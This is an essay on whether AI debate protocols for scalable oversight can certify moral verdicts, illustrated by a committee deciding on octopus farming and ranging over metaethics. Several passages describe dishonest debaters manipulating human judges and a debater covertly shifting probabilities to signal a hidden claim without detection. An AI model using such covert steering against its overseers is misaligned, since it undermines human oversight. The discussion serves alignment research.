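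Lechner and colleagues model two debaters who face a series of questions and a judge whose standards they don't know. After each debate, the debaters learn the verdict but never the right answer. The researchers count how often the first debater proposes a wrong answer. In one example, the debaters know the right answer to all but one of the questions, but they don't know which of two arguments will persuade the judge of it. Debaters who each play to win can give wrong answers half the time, because knowing the truth doesn't help them win. Debaters who cooperate to find the right answers give at most one wrong answer.

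Competing debaters can also fail because of how their trainers score them. Any critic can lose every round if its opponent always has an argument that nobody could refute. If trainers judge critics by their worst possible result, a critic that never finds an objection therefore scores as well as any other. In one example, such a critic lets its opponent give wrong answers at least a quarter of the time on average. If the trainers instead count only the losses that the critic could have avoided, the opponent makes at most 1.5 mistakes in total on average, however many questions there are.

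The objection about computational power works well against the 2018 theorem, although Irving and colleagues had already called their complexity results analogies. It is weaker against the later protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Alice can answer her own claims, and they compare Bob's computing power with hers, so neither debater has to solve a PSPACE-hard problem. Worst-case guarantees are also useful for checking an untrusted AI, because a dishonest debater will look for the arguments that the check handles worst. Lechner and colleagues make a similar assumption when they let an adversary choose the questions.

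However, their emphasis on learning does matter for the ρ^d bound, which treats human judgement as a black box. Bob could do much better than a random check if he has learned which kinds of moral claims people tend to reject. But learning may also make obfuscation worse. If Alice reached her verdict by recognizing patterns in data, she may have no step-by-step argument to offer, and Barnes and Christiano thought debate handles this kind of knowledge badly.

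Having the debaters cooperate instead of compete wouldn't be safe. In Lechner and colleagues' cooperative version, both debaters try to give as few wrong answers as possible, but people use debate because they can't assume that an AI will try to do this.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes, even when the debaters cooperate. Let d now be the number of mistakes that the best learner makes with a perfect judge. If the judge gets k debates wrong, then in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where learners see the right answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes over a long series of questions. A committee that judges moral debates can't show its debaters the right answers, so they would have no independent way to tell its mistakes from its standards.

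## Whether the debate theorems hold for value claims

The proofs about debate treat the judge's answers as a black box, so they work the same way for factual and moral questions. But they concern what a program would output after consulting certain judges, and the octopus committee wants to know whether the law ought to ban octopus farming. To answer that from the program's output, the committee needs premises about moral questions and about people that the proofs don't supply.

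### Irving's case for debating moral questions

In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving, who led the 2018 paper, argued for using debate on moral questions. He takes both reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition to mean roughly what a person would conclude after thinking about a question very carefully for a very long time. Nobody can think for that long, so he wants a definition that people can also run as an algorithm. In debate, the tree of all possible arguments replaces the long reflection, and the debaters pick out the arguments that matter most.

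Irving expects that a much smarter person with a better answer than his could explain the reasons for it, though perhaps not how they found those reasons. He doesn't expect any "magic in decision making", and he makes no exception for ethics. A debate about what we should do would have to cover why actions are good, which involves ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

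He also thinks debate could correct moral mistakes people already make. In one experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of identical résumés, one under a white-sounding name and the other under a Black-sounding name. Employers called back significantly more of the applicants with white-sounding names. An employer may never think to ask whether the name influenced her, but a debater would raise the question if it could win the debate.

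In 2025, Irving and his colleagues at UK AISI were more cautious. They wrote a safety case for an AI that does research on AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Theirs excludes questions that involve value judgements and relies on people being less systematically biased about the rest.

To see what the exclusion avoids, we can compare two questions that the committee might want to debate:

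- Would a ban on octopus farming make fishing boats land more wild octopus over the next five years than they otherwise would?
- Ought the law to ban octopus farming?

In either case, the committee can trust the winner if five things are true:

1. The question has a fixed answer.
2. It breaks into smaller claims whose answers settle it.
3. Judges are mostly right about the smallest claims, and their errors aren't systematic.
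4. A judge gives the same answer to a claim whatever she has heard before.
5. The honest debater has the advantage.

### Is there a fixed answer?

The fishing question has a fixed answer, the same for whoever asks it, once the committee has said which waters it means and whether it is counting tonnes or animals. The answer may only be a probability, and the committee may never learn it, since it will see the catch with a ban or without one, but not both.

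Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers. A commenter on UK AISI's safety case distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find from questions with no true answer, where people have to weigh their intuitions to discover what they want to do. He put ethics in the second group. He agreed that choosing a bad way to deliberate could waste most of the value of the future, but he thought this was a separate problem from getting debate to work.

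The debate produces a winner even if the moral question has no fixed answer. One program might start from the interests of animals and another from the liberty of farmers, and an honest debater could win with "ban" under the first and "license" under the second. If the committee ran both programs and they disagreed, it would know that the question has no fixed answer or that at least one program is bad, but it would not know which explanation was right.

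Factual questions can also lack a fixed answer, usually because a word is vague. If the committee asks whether octopus will become "scarce", it can define the word by a number of tonnes and lose very little of what it meant to ask. It can't do the same with "ought". Suppose it stipulates that the law ought to ban whatever most citizens would approve of banning. Someone who knows that most citizens would approve can still ask whether they would be right, so the committee has replaced its question with a different one.

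Irving's remedy is to let a debater win with a third answer, that we don't know yet, when people disagree too much about a question or are too unreliable to answer it. He would be content if debate worked for many tasks but left metaethical disputes and the long-term future of humanity for later. He wouldn't trust even reflective equilibrium on everything. If it led to the conclusion that we should lock in our present values because they are great, he wouldn't believe it.

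He acknowledges that this depends on the strong assumption that we can safely make such decisions slowly. The committee may not be able to wait. If a company has already applied to open an octopus farm, answering "we don't know yet" leaves the current law in force, which will harm either the company or the octopuses.

### Moral holism and the smaller claims

Alice can split the fishing question into claims about how much farmed octopus a ban would remove from the market, how far prices would rise, and how many more boats would go out. A judge can consider each claim separately, and the answers can be combined with arithmetic.

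The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that whether a consideration counts for or against an act can depend on the other facts of the case, a view called holism about reasons. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if you stole the book from a library. A person's enjoyment normally counts in favour of an act, but enjoyment of a public execution counts against holding one. If holism is correct, a judge can't say whether diners' enjoyment of octopus counts in favour of licensing until she knows the rest of the case.

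Dancy also defends particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles at all. This is a bigger problem for debate, because the protocols need an agreed rule for combining the smaller answers and a particularist has no reason to expect one.

Holism alone doesn't separate values from facts. Dancy supports it partly with an example about ordinary evidence. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if I have taken a drug that swaps how red and blue things look, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The same is true in the fishing question. Higher prices normally bring out more boats, but may not if the boats have already used up their quotas. Alice can deal with this by adding a claim that the boats still have quota left. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that moral principles can include conditions too. For example, a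 principle could be that enjoyment counts in favour of an act unless it is enjoyment of someone's suffering.

The extra conditions increase the number of repetitions a debate needs. In the earlier case, 20 considerations supported a ban and any 15 would have been enough. Its sensitivity to errors, ρ, was 3.3, and a five-round debate needed about 410 repetitions. If the considerations support a ban only when nobody depends on the farms for food, an error about this one condition would reverse the verdict, so the condition adds 1 to ρ, raising it to 4.3. If every round has this form, the debate needs about 1,500 repetitions. With five such conditions, ρ is 8.3 and the debate needs about 40,000.

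At the extreme, the force of every consideration might depend on all the others. The judge would then have to read the whole case to answer any of the smaller questions, so splitting it up would not reduce her work.

She might still be good at judging whole cases. Irving admits that debate has no good way to use this kind of skill. His example is someone who has looked at a lot of past weather and just feels that it will rain tomorrow. We can find out how good that forecaster is by keeping a record of her forecasts. It is much harder to see how we could keep such a record for someone who just feels that octopus farming is wrong.

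UK AISI also considers false claims that break down into plausible ones because a word changes meaning from one to the next. For instance, Alice might get a judge to agree that farming harms octopuses, where "harm" includes any frustration of what an animal wants. She might then get another judge, who takes "harm" to mean serious injury, to agree that the law ought to ban harming animals. Cross-examination can expose this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob gives probabilities, doesn't penalize it.

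The smaller claims can also fail to add up when the judge is a group. Irving mentions a standard result about voting, which we can illustrate with three committee members and the argument from the section on formal proofs:

| Member | Farming causes severe suffering for a minor benefit | The law ought to ban any practice that does this | The law ought to ban farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
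| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. Alice can therefore win with "ban" if the debate ends with votes on the premises, but she loses if the members vote on the conclusion.

Alternatively, each person could reach reflective equilibrium separately before anyone votes. Irving thinks this could be disastrous if it gave power to the wrong person's conclusions. He expects that some mixture of the two methods is necessary but doesn't know what it would look like. Votes on factual claims can produce the same pattern. One majority could accept that prices will rise, another could accept that higher prices mean more fishing, and a third could deny that fishing will increase. But data from other fisheries could help show which majority was wrong.

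### Errors that judges share

Suppose each of 101 judges has a 30% chance of answering a question wrongly, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in 50,000. But if 30% of questions mislead all the judges in the same way, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, however many judges there are. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training and worries only about systematic ones.

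The committee could look for systematic errors about fishing by asking judges about past fishery closures and comparing their answers with the records. Where there is nothing to compare with, UK AISI suggests checking whether people's judgements look roughly reasonable and whether they show any known bias. It notes that people may also have unknown biases.

Irving proposes a test of this kind for moral judgement, using the paired résumés. We can know that an applicant's name shouldn't matter without knowing how good the applicant is. If a debater can make a judge reject a résumé by subtly exploiting the name, debate has failed the test. But the test works only for features that we already agree are irrelevant. If all the judges care less about octopuses because they don't have expressive faces, only someone who already suspects that faces don't matter would think to test whether they affect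 the judgement.

Some philosophers argue that the errors could affect moral judgement as a whole. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection gave our ancestors whatever moral attitudes helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true. Selection also shaped eyesight, but people who see cliffs accurately tend to live longer, and it is less clear that true moral beliefs would have helped anyone survive or reproduce. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad explore what these arguments mean for the main technical approaches to aligning AI. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which delegates for rival moral theories negotiate over what to do, so the decision doesn't depend on any one theory being right.

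Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way for debate to tolerate some systematic error. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The questions come from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each one arises. Bob, who is arguing against Alice's claim, may choose a classifier R that marks questions he thinks people get wrong. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. His classifier has to satisfy

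Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ,

where R(x) = 1 means that he has marked x.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. This protects the committee because Bob could mark exactly the questions people get wrong and correct the answers. So if ε is large enough, a false claim can't win just because the judges share a mistake.

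Bob can't list all the questions he wants to mark, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, and the judge can test him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must have worked out in advance which questions might matter.

Irving also points out that the choice of μ is a problem. μ could describe the questions people normally answer or the ones that debates lead to, and these may be very different. If people are wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, skilled debaters might still steer almost every debate into that 1%. The committee can observe which questions the trained debaters produce, but it may know little about how reliably people answer such unusual questions.

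Wei Dai raised two further difficulties in a comment on the post. Irving had asked for assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but Dai didn't see how one could verify ε, because for many of the questions we would want to ask people, we have no source of true answers to check theirs against.

He presented his second difficulty through an analogy in which the human judge is replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any program halts, and Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program does. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob can reject every relevant one. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

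The same thing could happen in the octopus debate. If μ covers a million moral questions equally and ε is 1%, Bob may mark 10,000 of them. If only 200 concern octopus farming, he can mark them all. If the committee restricted μ to those 200, he could mark only two, but the committee would then have to know how often people are wrong about octopus farming in particular.

In reply, Irving suggested two ways to set ε. The first is to compare ordinary answers with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time, which are more accurate in some cases. If we know μ, this comparison gives some idea of the error rate. The second is to raise ε until the AI stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". He didn't respond to the analogy with the halting oracle.

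Both suggestions work better for the fishing question than for the octopus farming question. Experts who spend a month on the fishing question can show that their method is more accurate by applying it to past closures. If ethicists spend a month on octopus farming, we learn how often reflection changes people's answers, but that is an error rate only if the new answers are right. If the ethicists share everyone else's bias, the two sets of answers will agree and ε will look like zero. The second suggestion requires a separate measure of progress in ethics by which to adjust ε, and the committee has none.

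### Judges who remember what they heard

Unlike an oracle, a judge remembers earlier questions. Irving described an informal trial debate between two people about whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP. The judge had some background but didn't know the field. Irving was the honest debater, and the judge slightly misunderstood how he had framed the question. Nobody noticed, so the misunderstanding lasted for the whole debate and made his side harder to defend.

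One way to check a factual claim is to ask somebody who hasn't heard the debate. A newcomer can look up whether landings rose after a particular fishery closure. She can also say whether the distress of an octopus matters morally, but her answer may differ from that of a judge who has spent a week hearing about animal minds, either because the judge learned something or because the debaters wore the judge down.

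The hidden state in Dai's model of philosophical reasoning, from *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, is a memory of this kind. In the discussion of UK AISI's safety case, he added that philosophy is path dependent, and that people are prone to accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He gave the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an apparent example. He also worried that a judge facing a kind of question she has never considered might answer in confusion or need a very long time to think, or that a debater might have chosen the question to mislead her.

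The theorems can allow for the judge's memory if we treat what she has heard as part of the question. The program then queries O(q, h), her answer to question q after hearing h, and the debaters predict that answer. But somebody has to choose h, including the order of the arguments, and the verdict may depend on that choice. For questions about fishing, the committee could choose the kind of briefing that has led to the most accurate answers about past closures. It has no comparable way to choose a briefing for moral questions.

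Irving replied to Dai that debaters might be able to recognize when a question is too unfamiliar for people to answer reliably. He compared this to Newtonian physics, which is false but works well at the speeds and sizes where people have tested it. An AI might know a better theory that it couldn't explain to us, but debate could still show that a question lies outside the range where our theory is reliable. The AI would then decline to answer. Irving thought people might be able to use existing philosophical theories in the same way, because they already know of cases where those theories fail.

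Dai objected that nobody can formally describe the questions on which those theories are right, and thought that an AI limited to Newtonian physics would do disastrously against an adversary with a better theory. Irving agreed that his approach limits what the AI can do and would fail in a world where only the better theory is good enough, but he thought there was a fair chance that we don't live in such a world. His analogy is weaker for ethics than for physics, though, because physicists find the limits of a theory by measurement, while philosophers usually find them by asking people to judge difficult cases.

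### Whether honesty wins, and what else the winner can do

Besides the paired résumés, Irving proposed a second test of whether honest debaters win in front of real people on moral questions. Two experts who agree on the answer debate each other, and a coin toss decides which of them must argue for the opposite. The researchers then count how often the liar wins.

This would be a demanding test in physics, where experts agree about many things that surprise everyone else. But moral philosophers agree mostly about questions the judge has probably already decided, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. An honest debater could win easily on those questions and still have no advantage on a disputed one, such as whether octopus farming is wrong.

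Another commenter on UK AISI's safety case found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths. He expected each to try to manipulate the judge instead. One co-author was also unsure, but replied that honesty is more likely to win when a debate keeps narrowing to one claim, because a debater can then lose through a single inconsistent or manipulative step and can't hide it among many others.

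Even when the honest answer wins, the debater who gave it may also have influenced what the judge believes about another question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She can do this truthfully while choosing evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance, even though the judge didn't ask about neglect.

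They prove this is possible in the doubly efficient protocol, where Alice states the probability of each step's outcome and Bob may object if she is wrong. Alice raises all her probabilities by a small amount Δ if the hidden claim is true and lowers them by Δ if it is false. Bob and the judge can only estimate the true probabilities from samples, so they don't notice a small enough shift. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the true probability that the program says "yes". Here d is about 150 × K, and K measures how strongly the output depends on small changes.

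The information the transcript gives about the hidden claim grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, where T is the number of steps, until little is left to reveal. If K is 1, Δ can be almost 1/2,400, and Δ² × T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem doesn't specify a constant factor, so the actual number of steps could be quite different. It also assumes that the outcome of every step has a probability between 1% and 99%.

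The result matters more for moral questions because judges remember earlier debates, though it doesn't show that dishonest answers beat honest ones. Suppose Alice wins a debate about octopus farms honestly, but the true evidence she chooses makes farmers in general look cruel. If the same judges then hear a debate about pigs, they may answer differently than they would have.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also object to a small error that persists in one direction over the last W steps. This exposes any constant shift of at least 1/(d√W). An Alice who shifts her probabilities by that much wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60%. The judge must do more work to check the longer record. They claim only that this limits the strategy they studied. Alice could, for example, keep the average error close to zero by shifting her probabilities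 up on odd steps and down on even ones to signal that the hidden claim is true, and doing the reverse if it is false.

### A weaker theorem for values

Most of these difficulties also affect hard factual questions. Evidence may have to be weighed as a whole, groups can vote inconsistently on facts, and judges remember what they have heard. Dai's objection about measuring ε also applies to some of these questions. There may be a fact about what an octopus feels, for example, but nobody can look it up to see how often judges are wrong.

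Two difficulties are specific to values. A moral question may have no fixed answer even after everyone has defined their terms, and natural selection may have shaped moral judgement independently of moral truth. Philosophers dispute both claims, so the committee can't assume either that the theorems' premises hold for values or that they fail.

UK AISI's safety case describes a hypothetical procedure, M, that would take an enormous amount of computation. M goes through every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide each path. The safety case claims separately that debate gives nearly the same outputs as M and that M's outputs are mostly true. Only the second claim needs the doubtful premises about moral truth and shared errors.

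Part of the debate theorems still holds for value claims. Roughly, if the program M, the panel of judges and a rule for what each judge hears before she answers are all fixed, an honest debater will usually win by defending M's actual output, even if the judges are wrong. The debater must be able to run M and predict the judges' answers, and small changes in those answers must not have too large an effect.

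The committee could use Irving's rule about rejected answers to measure how much disagreement a verdict can withstand, rather than how often people are wrong. It would repeat the debate with larger and larger values of ε and note the largest at which Alice still wins. Suppose that 200 moral questions bear on octopus farming, and Alice can defend a ban even when Bob may rewrite the answers to any six. Any other panel that disagrees with this one on no more than six of the questions would then reach the same verdict.

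Nobody has to know the true answers to establish this, so Dai's objection about measuring ε doesn't apply. His analogy with the halting oracle still applies, so the six questions have to come from the 200 relevant ones and not from ethics in general. Irving is unsure how much his rule guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. The verdict could still be wrong if both panels share a mistake about a seventh question.

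## What a judge's acceptance shows on rival accounts of moral truth

Suppose the octopus verdict has passed every check so far. The machine has a valid certificate of execution, its ranking contains no circle, an honest debater has defended "ban" even with some of the judges' answers changed, and the committee accepts the result. What the committee has learned about the claim that the law ought to ban octopus farming depends on what would make it true.

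### Acceptance as evidence

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the committee's acceptance is evidence that the verdict is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the committee would accept a wrong verdict.

Suppose the verdict "ban" starts with a 50% chance of being right, and the committee accepts 90% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones. Its acceptance then raises the chance to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If a persuasive machine could get the committee to accept 80% of wrong verdicts, acceptance would raise the chance to only about 53%.

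In this example, rejecting more wrong verdicts helps far more than accepting more right ones. If the committee accepted only 5% of wrong verdicts, the share of accepted verdicts that are right would rise from 75% to about 95%. If it accepted every right verdict but still accepted 30% of wrong ones, that share would rise only to 77%. But the committee has no known moral truths against which to measure either acceptance rate.

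### Idealized judges

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act wrong is to say, roughly, that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. If Firth is right, the committee's acceptance is good evidence only if an ideal observer would react as the members do. The members can get closer to this ideal by studying octopuses and excluding anyone who owns shares in a farm, but they will never know every fact.

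A certificate of execution would show more under ideal observer theory than under realism. If the program really modelled an ideal observer, the certificate would show that farming is wrong. But Richard Brandt objected that two ideal observers might react differently, in which case the certificate would show only how one of them reacts.

Peter Railton's account starts with what is good for a particular person, which he takes to be what that person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without mistakes. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Railton then explains moral rightness, roughly, as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally.

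Lonnie can check this advice without becoming fully informed, because he will feel better after drinking clear fluids. The committee could similarly try a temporary ban and ask people about it later. But people often come to approve of whatever they get used to, and the committee can't ask the octopuses.

Michael Smith holds that we have reason to do what our fully rational selves would want us to do in our actual circumstances. He gives the example of a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A fully rational version of him would shake hands himself but would advise the angry player to leave the court. Similarly, a certificate that an ideal parliament would ban octopus farming might not show that a real parliament should, since the real one may be unable to enforce the ban.

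Smith also thinks that claims about reasons are true only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Like "no objection succeeds", the claim that they would converge has no obvious short certificate, since agreement among 1,000 fully rational people doesn't rule out a dissenter elsewhere.

### Detecting the truth or making it true

An idealized judge might only be good at detecting moral truth. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* defines a stronger view, idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if and only if she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization, and these idealized attitudes make it valuable.

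David Enoch has argued that people who hold this view have no good reason to idealize. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes his comparison with a watch. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we would have no such reason to check. Enoch concludes that the natural reason to improve a judge is that there is an independent truth to detect. If so, even a perfect certificate of the ideal judge's opinion gives the committee only evidence of that truth.

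Sobel replies with the example of a test to find which ice cream someone likes best. We might have her rinse her mouth between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them. These steps give her a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like, but a flavour is her favourite only because she likes it most. We can design the test without knowing which flavour she will like best.

If Sobel's reply works for moral verdicts, the committee could evaluate each idealizing step in a program without first knowing the right answer. But he defends it as an account of what is good for a person. The ice-cream taster knows best what she enjoys, whereas the citizens are judging a practice that mainly affects octopuses.

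### What follows from the judge's own values

According to Sharon Street's constructivism, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has this reason would withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. This account doesn't need an omniscient judge. Suppose Anna, one of the committee members, thinks it is wrong to distress dogs for a trivial pleasure and that an animal's species makes no moral difference in itself. If octopuses feel distress and eating them is a trivial pleasure, her own views support a ban, even if she has never noticed that they do.

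The machine could give Anna a short argument from these premises, and she is in a good position to say whether she accepts them. But she may also think that the law shouldn't destroy people's livelihoods. To certify that "ban" withstands scrutiny from everything she values, the machine would have to show that none of her other judgements outweighs the argument, now or after further thought. Her acceptance is evidence that none does, but she can still be wrong about what her own values imply.

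Ben, another member, might care about animals only as property. If all his judgements fit together, he could reject the ban without making a mistake. Street accepts such results even in extreme cases, such as a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun. A certificate for Anna therefore doesn't show whether Ben should accept the ban.

Street's view also changes what counts as a shared error. If all the judges care less about octopuses because octopuses don't have expressive faces, a realist can say they have all missed the truth. For Street, they are mistaken only if caring less about octopuses for this reason conflicts with something else they value.

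### Verdicts that a fair procedure makes right

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice:

- Perfect: there is an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If equal slices are fair, the person who cuts the cake can take the last slice.
- Imperfect: there is an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, yet a properly conducted trial can convict an innocent person.
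- Pure: there is no independent standard, so whatever outcome a fair procedure produces is fair. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets.

When the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, a record of the procedure also shows that the division was fair, as long as the cutter wants a large slice and can cut accurately. A perfect transcript of a criminal trial still leaves open whether the defendant did it. In pure procedural justice, where a fair procedure makes the outcome fair, proof that the procedure was followed could settle the matter if everyone agrees that the procedure was fair.

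Suppose Parliament has decided to license exactly one octopus farm, and 1,000 equally qualified people apply. It draws lots, and the winner ought to get the licence only because she won. A certificate that the operator ran the published lottery with the publicly drawn number is therefore enough to show that she ought to get it.

Rawls adds that people must actually carry out a pure procedure. Any of the 1,000 applicants could have won a fair lottery, so an applicant has no claim to the licence just because she could have won. This condition is a problem for idealized reflection, because the machine ran models of the citizens but the citizens themselves never held the discussion. In Christiano's formalization, the models aren't run either.

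The citizens could vote beforehand to let their models decide, as they might agree to let a computer draw lots. The run would then get its authority from a procedure they had actually adopted, so the committee would need both a certificate of the run and evidence that the citizens understood what they were agreeing to.

Rawls's own theory relies on imagining people who choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. Murphy (1999) mentions that critics such as Ronald Dworkin have questioned whether decisions by imaginary people bind real ones. Rawls answered that the conditions of the choice express requirements that real people already accept, or would accept on reflection. That answer relies on people's judgement of the procedure, which the committee hoped to replace with a certificate.

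The octopus question may not be a case of pure procedural justice. If farming wrongs octopuses, a fair agreement among human beings doesn't make it acceptable. The citizens' discussion would then resemble a trial, which can be fair and still reach the wrong verdict, so a certificate that the discussion was run correctly would not settle whether octopus farming is acceptable.

### Advisers who have changed too much

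If an idealized version of a person determines what is good for her, that version has to represent her. Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions behind such theories: a person's good has to be connected with what moves her, and her motives are better when she knows the facts. These intuitions can conflict, because learning enough may give her motives very different from her current ones.

David Sobel (1994) and Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argue that this conflict is serious. They discuss a person's good rather than moral rightness, but their arguments also affect Railton's account of rightness, which starts from each person's good, and Yudkowsky's proposal, which extrapolates individual people.

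One of Rosati's arguments has roughly these steps:

1. A person's good must connect with what she cares about, or could care about when she is calm and has the available information.
2. To understand all her possible lives fully, her adviser needs emotional capacities that she may lack.
3. Those capacities can change what the adviser cares about.
4. She may therefore have no concern for what the adviser recommends, or for the fact that the adviser recommends it.

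Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. But if she has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as the wishes of a chocolate-loving version of herself would not move her to order chocolate pie if she hated chocolate.

Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers want. He also notes that the argument doesn't apply to some similar theories, such as one in which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) offers another reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting a person's ideals among her motives. A woman who lacks empathy but wishes she had more would then have a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser. The reply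 doesn't help with someone who is content to lack empathy.

Rosati also doubts that any single adviser could compare very different lives. If you choose between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity, you also choose the feelings with which you will later judge that life, whereas choosing peach ice cream over liquorice leaves your tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so easily that she would have no stable personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

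Sobel's 1994 argument begins with the claim that the adviser can't learn what a life is like from descriptions and has to experience it. But if she lives several lives in turn, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. Someone who has already lived as a film star can't experience a sheltered Amish life the way someone who had never known anything else would. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 orders, and each order might produce an adviser with different preferences.

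The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubts that this would produce one sound judge, since nobody knows how a mind would cope with so many conflicting memories. The adviser might also find her ordinary self so limited that she thought it would be better off dead.

Participants in the forum discussion *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gave several replies:

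- A program can model what a life would be like without living it, so it needn't forget anything or go mad.
- First-hand experience can mislead. A man addicted to heroin may think heroin is a wonderful idea, but that is no reason to give him any.
- If several idealized versions of a person disagree, they can negotiate in a kind of parliament.
- An adviser who looks down on her ordinary self should recommend improving that self, not ending its life.

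The replies make an adviser easier to build, but they don't explain why an ordinary person should accept her authority. Somebody has to decide how much a modelled desire counts and how the parliament votes. Another participant asked why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person if people don't accept it as a final solution to their disagreements with each other.

Many comparisons don't need such an adviser. In a discussion of Sobel's paper, *Against utilitarianism*, a commenter compares a day spent reading a good book with a day spent being beaten up by baboons. Anyone can tell which day is better without living through both. Sobel's argument is strongest when the people whose lives are being compared care about different things.

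The machine could try to lead a citizen to a distant verdict gradually, by showing that each year's version of her would trust the next. This would take 300 steps, one for each simulated year. If each step had an independent 99% chance of preserving what she cares about, the chance that all 300 did would be about 5%. At 99.9% per step, it would be about 74%. She can realistically examine only the first few steps.

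### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's proposal would give an ordinary person a much simpler task. Before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer with a single bit. The judge could stop the project but couldn't ask for changes. Yudkowsky writes that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", because a judge who could adjust the outcome would be taking over the world.

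In this kind of check, a judge can reject a visible disaster, such as a program having killed everyone, without knowing what caused it. But the judge would miss harms that a person can't see in the time available, and outcomes that look good only because the judge shares the designers' mistakes.

A judge can also reject good outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Many would be horrified that federal law treated Black people as equals, and he thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He expects something about a good future to horrify us too, and asks whether people in the past should be able to veto the future.

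The table gives an invented example with 100 possible verdicts. The judge vetoes 90% of the bad ones, and 30% of the good ones because they look wrong at first.

| | Judge approves | Judge vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 good verdicts | 56 | 24 |
| 20 bad verdicts | 2 | 18 |

A randomly chosen verdict has a 20% chance of being bad, but one the judge approves has a 3.4% chance. Suppose each good verdict gains G and each bad one loses L, compared with leaving things as they are. Across 100 verdicts, the judge's vetoes prevent losses of 18L and forgo gains of 24G, so they are worthwhile if L is more than 4/3 of G. An irreversible mistake by a powerful AI easily meets that condition, but a mistaken ban on octopus farming may not, because Parliament could repeal it after three years.

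A refusal may lead to harm, although Yudkowsky says that it leaves humanity no worse off than before. Octopuses may suffer while the designers start again, or a less careful group may finish its AI first.

Retrying weakens the check as well. If each bad design has an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% for three bad designs and 81% for sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he equates to about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. He thought a team whose first attempt failed should rethink its whole strategy before trying again.

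The weight the judge's horror deserves also depends on the account of moral truth. For a realist, the horror is evidence from a moral sense that has often been wrong. On an ideal-adviser theory, it might show only that the judge knows much less than the adviser. On Street's view, it may express a value that belongs to the judge's own standpoint, so whether the verdict is correct depends partly on that value, though the value may not hold up under scrutiny.

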